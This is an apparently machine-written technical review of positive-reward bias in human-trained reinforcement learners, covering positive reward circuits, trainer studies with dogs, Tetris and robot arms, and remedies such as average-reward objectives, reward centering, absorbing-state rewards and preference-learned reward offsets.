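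Real people mostly failed to do so. They taught every program to stay on the path, but only the two message-reading programs reliably went on to the house. The reward maximisers stayed on the path collecting praise and did not go inside. The planners generally did worse than the Q-learners, even though they were better at maximising reward. Knox and Stone had seen something similar in the episodic task with a pit, where the better planner learned less well from its trainers.

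Trainers did not reduce their praise for learners that exploited it. In all three experiments, rewards for the first three steps of the correct route were no lower for reward maximisers than for the message-reading programs. In the first experiment, the planners received slightly more reward than the Q-learners.

This can be reconciled with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers turned mainly negative when their agents were far-sighted, because a trainer can keep praising correct steps while punishing wrong ones more often or more severely. Ho and colleagues list heavier punishment and reduced praise as two ways to break a circuit, but their test of adaptation covers only reduced praise. The trainers may therefore have become harsher without this test showing it, though not harsh enough to get the learners into the house.

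Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward as communication, but positive circuits are weaker evidence for this than their article suggests. Randløv and Alstrøm certainly meant their bicycle agent to maximise its reward, and they created a circuit by mistake. Ho and colleagues themselves note that people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. A dog trainer could also intend each treat as an incentive and not notice the circuit.

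These trainers' continued praise is better evidence, since they watched the loop happen. Even so, someone who sees a dog pacing may not realise that the treats are causing it. To rule this out, an experimenter could explain to some trainers exactly how the learner uses reward, then see whether they change their feedback.

### Praise as a message about value

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), published between the two experimental papers, sets out a theory of why people would reward each other in this way. The theory starts from the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, whereas opening the jar has value only because it leads to the honey.

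Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to walk to a button and gives it food for each step in the right direction. If the pigeon treats the food as a reward to maximise, it has a reason to walk back and earn food for the same steps again. If it instead takes the food to mean that the step leads somewhere good, it has a reason to continue to the button and no reason to go back.

Knox and Stone had made a related point about Tetris, where an attentive trainer's signal already takes the future into account. Ho and colleagues add two advantages for the learner. It keeps what it has learned after the trainer leaves, because it does not take silence to mean that the action has become worthless. It can also draw conclusions about steps it has not taken. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing on a chair can work out that she also disapproves of the next steps, climbing on the counter and playing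 with the knife.

These inferences require some understanding of what the teacher wants. The evidence that people can make them comes mostly from studies of how children imitate adults, and the researchers acknowledge that few experiments have tested these abilities with reward and punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues later tested them with punishment in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), and found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

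A message about value is not quite the same as a message about correctness, and the difference might explain state training. Suppose the house is worth 1, each step into the garden costs 1, and γ is 0.9. From the path tile next to the house, the three possible moves have these values:

| Move | Value |
|---|---|
| Into the house | 1 |
| Back along the path | 0.81 |
| Down into the garden | −0.19 |

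A trainer who reported these values would praise both moves on the path and punish only the step into the garden. The 16 state trainers followed this pattern, which a strict theory of right and wrong does not explain. If the trainer also gave slightly less praise for the step back, a learner with γ = 0 would still go to the house.

This is only one possible explanation. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, or that they assumed a dog could recognise path tiles as a type.

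### Encouragement, ignored punishment or communication

Thomaz and colleagues proposed that Sophie's trainers were encouraging the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because the robot seemed to ignore it. Either would explain why trainers praised more than they punished. The idea that trainers use reward to communicate explains why they don't make the rewards around a loop cancel out. A trainer who honestly marks every action as right or wrong would give more praise than punishment only if the agent was usually right. All three explanations could therefore be true at once.

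Some of the evidence still favours one over another:

| Observation | Encouragement | Ignored punishment | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Sophie's trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits if most early actions were sensible |
| A separate way to reward the robot evened out praise and punishment | Predicts it | Does not predict it | Does not predict it |
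| Trainers created circuits for dogs they saw only once | Compatible | Cannot explain it | Predicts it |
| Tetris agents that cleared almost no lines got more praise than punishment | Predicts it | Compatible | Fits only if many single placements were good |
| Far-sighted agents got more punishment | Does not predict it | Fits if punishment had a visible effect | Fits, since these agents made more mistakes |
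| Trainers kept praising the correct steps of a learner that was looping | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The dogs that appeared only once are the clearest evidence against ignored punishment as a general cause of circuits, because no trainer saw any of them disregard a scolding. The people who trained a single dog also thought it was paying attention, although it was following a script. They rated its responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and nobody chose the lowest rating.

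Encouragement is the best explanation for unearned praise, such as the praise given to the failing Tetris agents. The main experimental support for this explanation is still the 2008 study that gave trainers a separate channel for encouragement.

Loftin and colleagues found that many trainers stay silent after mistakes, which fits all three explanations. A trainer may stay silent to be kind, because punishment seems useless, or because they expect the learner to understand that no praise means "wrong". Loftin and colleagues based their program, SABL, on the third explanation, but it works the same way whatever the trainer's motive.

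### Counts of praise and punishment since 2012

Researchers often cite positive-reward bias, but new measurements of it are scarce, and some studies that could have measured it did not report it. In one such study, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people use keys for +1 and −1 to train TAMER agents to play Tetris. Sixteen used the ordinary screen. Another 16 also saw a chart of the agent's scores and gave 165% more feedback than the first group. The remaining 19 saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about its moves and gave 390% more than the first group.

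The article reports how often people pressed the keys overall but not how often they pressed each one, so it gives no ratio of praise to punishment. It does show that a small change to the screen can multiply the amount of feedback, so a balance measured with one interface may not hold for another.

Three later studies give figures for the balance itself:

| Trainers | What they judged | Balance of feedback |
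|---|---|---|
| 39 people, Ho and colleagues | Every move in the nine-tile grid, once each | Average of −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| One expert, Li and colleagues' demonstration study of 2019 | TAMER agents learning a 30-cell grid without a demonstration | 18% to 25% positive |
| 14 people, Eggers and colleagues, plain robot face | Four attempts by a robot arm, two of them failures | 1.71 positive signals for each negative one |
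| The same 14 people, cute robot face | Four attempts by a robot arm, two of them failures | 2.65 positive signals for each negative one |

One study found balanced feedback, one mainly negative feedback, and one mainly positive feedback. Results from Loftin and colleagues' much larger samples were also mixed.

The designs differ too much for a combined estimate. The expert knew the algorithm and kept training until the agent succeeded, and ordinary users may do neither. The dog experiment had trainers use a slider to respond to every move, with "doing nothing" as one of the options. A trainer with two keys can leave a mistake unpunished without making a decision, and unpunished mistakes were the main source of surplus praise in Loftin and colleagues' data. The slider may therefore have led people to give punishments they would not otherwise have given.

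### Cute robots

The two ratios for a robot arm come from Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*. They suspected that a cute robot would get more undeserved praise, much as some players in Bartneck and colleagues' quiz did not want to punish AIBO. Their robot, a MOVO, had to pick up a soft toy and put it in a marked place. A tablet displayed its face, which had either large eyes in the middle or smaller eyes higher up. The face with large eyes scored 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness, and the other scored 2.79.

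Each person judged four recorded attempts with each face and could press a key for positive or negative feedback at any time. Two of the four attempts succeeded or came very close, and two clearly failed. Someone who gave one signal per attempt, based only on the outcome, would have a ratio of 1.

The ratio was higher for the cute face, but the difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061). That test counted only a difference in the predicted direction, and a test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.12. Eggers and colleagues call the study a pilot and say they can't confidently claim an effect of cuteness.

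The ratios are also less clear evidence of a general surplus than they seem, because they are averages of individual ratios, and such averages exaggerate praise. Suppose one person gives three positive signals for each negative one, and another gives three negative signals for each positive one. Their ratios are 3 and 0.33, which average 1.67, although the two people together are balanced. The ratio for the plain face is almost the same as this average. The ratio for the cute face is harder to explain this way, but it varied greatly from person to person (standard deviation 2.26).

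A failed attempt can also contain good moves. A person who praised the arm for reaching the toy and punished it for dropping the toy would have a ratio of 1, even though the attempt failed completely. To measure undeserved praise, the researchers would need to know which movement prompted each key press, as Loftin and colleagues did for each of the dog's runs.

Several people encouraged both robots aloud, and one said the robot "is trying his best". This is similar to the encouragement explanation from Sophie's Kitchen. But the MOVO was not learning, so feedback didn't affect what it did next. None of the counts in the table comes from ordinary users training a physical robot that learned from them, which is the situation that matters most for household robots.

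### Claims that go beyond the counts

Citations can make the bias look better established than it is, because figures can be misreported from one paper to the next. Eggers and colleagues write that 17% of the people who trained Tetris agents kept giving positive feedback despite terrible performance. The figure seems to come from the eight trainers in Knox and Stone's recount whose agents failed. Eight is 17% of all 46 trainers, but 30% of the 27 who trained Tetris agents, so the mistake makes the problem look smaller.

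Ho and colleagues likewise call the results of letting people train machines by reward "spectacularly disappointing", and cite only Cobot. Cobot's designers reported difficulties with changing tastes and scarce feedback, not with positive circuits.

Eggers and colleagues also proposed a remedy. Their version of TAMER tracks how well the trainer's feedback agrees with a reward that a programmer has written. If agreement falls too low, the program randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. In a small grid game called Wumpus World, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18 when two thirds of the feedback was positive. The new version did better but stayed below zero for all ten episodes.

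They present this as a way out of positive circuits. But TAMER ignores future reward, so it is trapped by praise for a mediocre action rather than by the total reward around a circuit. Random punishment can get the robot out of this trap, but it also penalises actions that deserved the praise. The method also needs a programmed reward to tell which praise is undeserved, and the robot could learn from that reward directly.

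## Removing the offset from reward, 2017 to 2026

If a trainer's generosity adds about the same amount to every reward, a program can estimate that amount and subtract it without working out which praise was undeserved. Several methods do roughly this while keeping the learner far-sighted. Most of their designers were solving other problems and tested the methods with programmed or learned reward, so their value for a live trainer is largely inferred.

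### Reward per step

In a continuing task, a learner can do without discounting if it ranks policies by how much reward they bring per step. The long-run average reward of a policy π is

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t]$$

In the continuing version of the two-cell corridor, this ranks repeated trips to the goal (1 a step) above pacing (0.25). To value a single state, the learner adds up how far each later reward lies above or below the average:

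$$\tilde{v}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(R_t - r(\pi)\bigr) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

Researchers call this the differential value. It has no discount factor, and an offset cancels out of it. If the trainer adds c to every reward, the average also rises by c, and (R + c) − (r + c) is still R − r. For an agent that always goes to the goal, one step back from B gives −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. Without the trainer's offset of 0.25, the average would be 0.75, and the step back would also give −0.75 − 0.75 = −1.5.

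An undiscounted objective can therefore suit a trainer who gives mostly positive reward, provided that the robot maximizes average reward per step rather than the sum of rewards, and that the task is continuing. If the robot stays at the goal forever and receives nothing there, its long-run average is zero, however much the trainer gave it for arriving, so pacing for a reward of 0.25 per step would score higher.

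Uneven praise is still a problem under the average-reward objective. Suppose the grid-world trainer gives 0.5 a step for pacing near the start and otherwise rewards only arrival at the water, 19 steps away. The arrival reward must exceed 9.5 for the trip to have the higher average. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the threshold was about 10.4, so switching to average reward hardly changes the outcome.

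Tests of this objective have mostly used simulated robots. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists several average-reward versions of modern algorithms. The designers of these versions compared them with discounted ones on simulated robots, using programmed reward.

### Reward centering

A designer can get much of the same benefit without giving up discounting. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result that David Blackwell published in 1962, which splits the discounted value of a state into three parts:

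$$v(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde{v}_\pi(s) + e(s)$$

The last part is an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The first part is the same in every state, so it cannot affect which action is best. But at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times the average reward, and an ordinary learner has to learn it separately for every state. Their smallest example is a cycle of three states in which one step earns 3 and the other two earn nothing:

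| γ | Ordinary values of the three states | Values with the average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in a state's ordinary value is about as large as the difference in value between the first and third states. Subtracting the average reward before learning removes the constant that all the values share and keeps the differences between states.

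The simplest way to estimate the average reward is to keep a running mean of the rewards received. This gives the average for the agent's current behavior, including its exploratory moves, whereas Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy. An error of k in the average leaves a constant of k/(1 − γ) in every value. In one test, the running mean settled near 0.5 when the true average was 0.25, an error that would leave a constant of 25 in every value at γ = 0.99.

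Naik and colleagues therefore update the average with the same error that Q-learning uses for its values:

$$\delta = R - \bar{R} + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta \qquad\qquad \bar{R} \leftarrow \bar{R} + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

R̄ is the estimated average reward, and η sets how fast that estimate changes. If a step turns out better than expected, the program raises both the value of that action and R̄. The version with a table of values provably converges under conditions much like those for ordinary Q-learning.

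Their main test was a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, but Q-learning with reward centering did not. At γ = 0.999, the learned values were typically about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it.

They then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queue task. This resembles a test of how a kind or harsh trainer affects a learner, but the shift was perfectly uniform, and the rewards in all the tasks were programmed rather than given by a trainer. The best policy was the same in all five versions, but ordinary Q-learning behaved differently in each, while the centred learner behaved about the same. Results were similar in three small control tasks, such as catching falling fruit.

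An offset can therefore slow the learner down even in a continuing task. Knox and Stone's argument that a constant is harmless in such tasks concerns the best policy. A planner for 30 cells can find that policy almost immediately, but most learners take longer.

### Would centering help with values that start at zero?

The local planner that Knox and Stone tested stayed near cells where the trainer had praised it, because unvisited cells kept their starting value of zero. Centering addresses this by subtracting the average reward. Once the program has estimated that average, say 0.5, visited cells also have values near zero, so unvisited ones no longer look worse.

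That would probably be enough for a learner like Sophie's, which puts rewards straight into a table of values. It would only partly fix the problem for a program with a reward model, because the model's predictions also start at zero. If the program subtracts 0.5 from every prediction, each imagined step through unknown cells gets a reward of −0.5, which again favors staying in place. The designer would have to subtract the average from the trainer's signals before they reach the model, so that an untried move counts as average. This is equivalent to starting the model at the trainer's average reward, which Knox and Stone suggested but did not test.

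VI-TAMER counts a step without feedback as zero, which centering would turn into −0.5, a mild punishment. This would be right for the many trainers who let mistakes pass without comment, but it would wrongly punish a robot whose trainer has stopped pressing the key because the robot is doing well, at least until the running average falls.

Even if all this worked, centering would only remove the pull towards familiar cells. It would give the robot no particular reason to explore, and the water in the grid world would still be 19 moves away. Centering might well help, but Naik and colleagues' experiments don't show whether it would, because they had no trainer who reacts to what the robot does.

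### Larger tasks, and nobody to carry the robot back

Wan, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and colleagues tested centering at a larger scale. They ran five well-known algorithms on continuing versions of simulated robot tasks and Atari games, again with programmed reward. Without centering, all the algorithms did poorly with a high discount factor or a shared offset. Centering made them insensitive to offsets and improved their performance on many tasks without reducing it on others.

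In the small tasks of 2024, a centred learner could use a γ arbitrarily close to 1 without losing final performance. But in the larger tasks, performance still declined at high γ, though much less sharply than without centring. A designer would still have to tune γ, which is awkward with a live trainer because every trial uses up some of the trainer's patience.

The same study is relevant to Knox and Stone's advice to make tasks continuing. In their version, the program still reset the robot to the start after each success. Wan and colleagues also removed resets altogether, and the algorithms generally did much worse. A simulated humanoid that had to stand up spent long periods in one small, badly rewarded set of positions. It escaped when the program returned it to a starting position at random, about once in 1,000 steps. A household robot would face the harder version, without resets, if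 nobody carried it back to the start.

Where resets remained, agents trained with rewards continuing after each reset earned more total reward in the continuing task than agents trained on the episodic version. They took actions that earned more and led to more frequent resets. Knox and Stone wanted this effect at the water.

### Episodes of fixed length

Making every attempt equally long also stops an offset from favouring delay. An offset of c then adds the same total to every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

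*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) removed variable-length episodes for a different reason, which was to keep the agent from getting information about the task that no person had provided. Its agents learned from people who watched two clips of one or two seconds and chose the better one. In the standard simulated robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent whose learned reward happens to be positive will avoid falling simply to keep collecting reward, and the results would then wrongly suggest that it learned to do so from people's choices.

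So they let attempts continue after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, so play became one continuous episode.

Giving every attempt a fixed length helps only if the robot keeps receiving reward after it reaches the goal. Suppose an attempt in the corridor always lasts 100 steps, and the robot reaches the goal after two and waits there. If waiting earns zero, the robot receives a total of 2, so it still does better by pacing, which earns 25. If the trainer also rewards waiting, at 0.5 a step, the total for reaching the goal and waiting rises to 51.

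Equal length does not rule out loops either. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting comparisons after the early part of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, playing extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program supplied the comparisons in that test, but a frozen reward model in the mountain car experiments had much the same weakness.

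Their main experiments did use people, mostly paid contractors, who made comparisons instead of sending the agents live reward. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning in simulated robot tasks.

### Why subtracting the mean is not enough

Christiano and colleagues also shifted the learned reward to a mean of zero. The comparisons gave them no reason to prefer any other level. Their model assumes that the probability of choosing clip 1 is

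$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}_1} + e^{\sum \hat{r}_2}}$$

where each sum adds up the predicted rewards in one clip. If both clips have k steps, adding c to every reward adds kc to both sums and leaves the probability unchanged.

Normalising was safe there because the agents did not experience endings, but it can do harm in an episodic task. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the reward is −1 for every step until the goal. The mean reward is −1, so every centred reward is zero, and the agent no longer has an incentive to reach the goal.

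Subtracting the mean reward can also create a positive circuit where there was none. Suppose an ordinary step earns −1, bumping into a wall earns −2, and the robot bumps into a wall on one step in five. The mean is −1.2. After subtraction an ordinary step earns +0.2, so at γ = 1 the robot does best by walking in circles forever and avoiding the walls. If the program keeps updating the mean, it rises to −1 as the bumps stop. An ordinary step then earns 0, and the robot gains nothing by either circling or finishing.

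Subtracting the mean reward may happen to help when the trainer is generous. If the corridor robot is pacing, its mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting this mean leaves a lap with a total reward of zero and the step to the goal with a reward of 0.75, so going to the goal becomes the better choice. This works because the mean comes from the pacing itself. If the mean includes many punished mistakes, it will be lower than the average reward for pacing, and pacing will still earn positive reward after the subtraction.

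### A reward for having finished

The remaining option in an episodic task is to change the value assigned to the end of an episode. Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert, arrived at this idea independently of work on human reward. In one popular method, a program called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward is often −log(1 − D), which increases with D and is never negative.

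Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that such a reward encourages the learner to survive, however good or bad the discriminator is. Their example has the same layout as the corridor, and the expert goes straight to the goal. For a learner that does one extra lap before finishing, an ideal discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first correct step and 0.48 for the step to the goal. The step back gets almost no reward because the expert never takes it. At γ = 0.99, the extra lap increases the learner's return unless the first reward is below about 2% of the second, and here it is 63%. The surplus comes from the choice of formula rather than from a trainer's kindness.

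In some tasks the same surplus helps the agent. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose attempt ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with a discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the expert's recordings had no influence. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. Surplus praise could presumably also make a training method look better than it is when the only task is to stay upright.

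The opposite formula, log D, is always negative, so an agent can do best by ending the attempt quickly. A third formula can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner from the expert, so agents trained with it also learn to finish too soon.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to stop assuming that the end is worth zero. The agent passes into an absorbing state that the discriminator judges like any other, and the last step is worth

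$$R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r(s_{\text{abs}})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r(s_abs) is the learned reward per step after the end. If the expert's recordings end at the goal, being finished looks expert-like and earns reward too. They found it much less stable to calculate the second term directly, so they had the learner estimate it from added steps in the absorbing state.

In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the reward after the end would have to be at least 0.24 a step to make finishing as good as pacing, which is close to the loop's average of 0.25. Knox and Stone had proposed a positive reward after the end but did not say how large it should be. This method learns the amount from data.

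The tests included a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward, the agent failed completely until a learned reward for the end was added, after which it learned quickly. Because people supplied demonstrations, the test provides little evidence about what a trainer at a keyboard would do. Such a trainer would have to keep sending signals while the robot stands at the goal, or the program would have to guess the missing signals.

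Later papers found drawbacks to the method. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that it turns a task of limited length into an endless one and needs extra software around the simulator. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a task may end in several ways, only some of which are successes.

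Knox and Stone's pit example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the pit is 5 steps away, the water is 19 steps away, and walking earns no reward. The trainer gives −1 for the pit and +1 for the water, and both lead to the same absorbing state, which gives 0.3 per step. At γ = 0.99, the pit is worth about 27.6 from the start and the water about 25.6, so the robot jumps into the pit. The obvious fix is to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state, so that the program can learn a different reward for each.

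### Offsets in reward learned from comparisons

A person who has to choose the better of two clips cannot be generous to both, so positive-reward bias in its usual form disappears. The reward still has an offset, but the comparisons don't determine it, so the learning program sets it more or less by accident.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people prefer the clip with fewer departures from the best behaviour, rather than the one with more reward. It shows that a program designed for preferences based on reward would then learn something close to the advantage of each action relative to the best one available. If the program learned this exactly, the best action in every state would have a reward of 0 and all others less, so no loop could have a positive total.

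But the program learns the advantages only up to an added constant. If the constant is too high, it creates a loop with positive total reward. If it is too low, an agent that adds up reward without discounting will finish the task even where it should carry on. The researchers compared such an agent with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two scored differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and in 73 of those, whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which agent would do better. The preferences were all computer-generated.

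Their partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of the task, with the reward fixed at zero for each step after it. Comparing these clips with others determines the reward's offset, which other comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose every correct step has a learned reward of x. A three-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step then totals x, and a clip of three correct steps elsewhere totals 3x. Someone who sees no mistake in either clip will call them equal, and the totals are equal only if x is 0.

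Adding such clips moved the highest reward in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. It is less clear how much the agents gained, because the main text describes a large benefit for the agent that added up reward, while the caption of the results chart attributes it to the other agent. The text is probably right, because adding a constant cannot change which action has the highest number. Knox and colleagues still warn that the learned reward often contains an arbitrary bias for or against ending the task. They observe that chatbot developers have avoided the issue by treating each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ = 0.

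They also tried subtracting the highest reward in each state from all the rewards in that state. In the corridor, this gives both correct steps a reward of 0 and the step back a reward of −1.5, so pacing is never the better choice, whatever the discount factor γ. The subtraction would also cancel a positive bias that varies from state to state. But an agent with these rewards takes the same actions at every γ as it does at γ = 0, and none of Knox and Stone's agents with γ = 0 found a way round the obstacle on the route they had learned.
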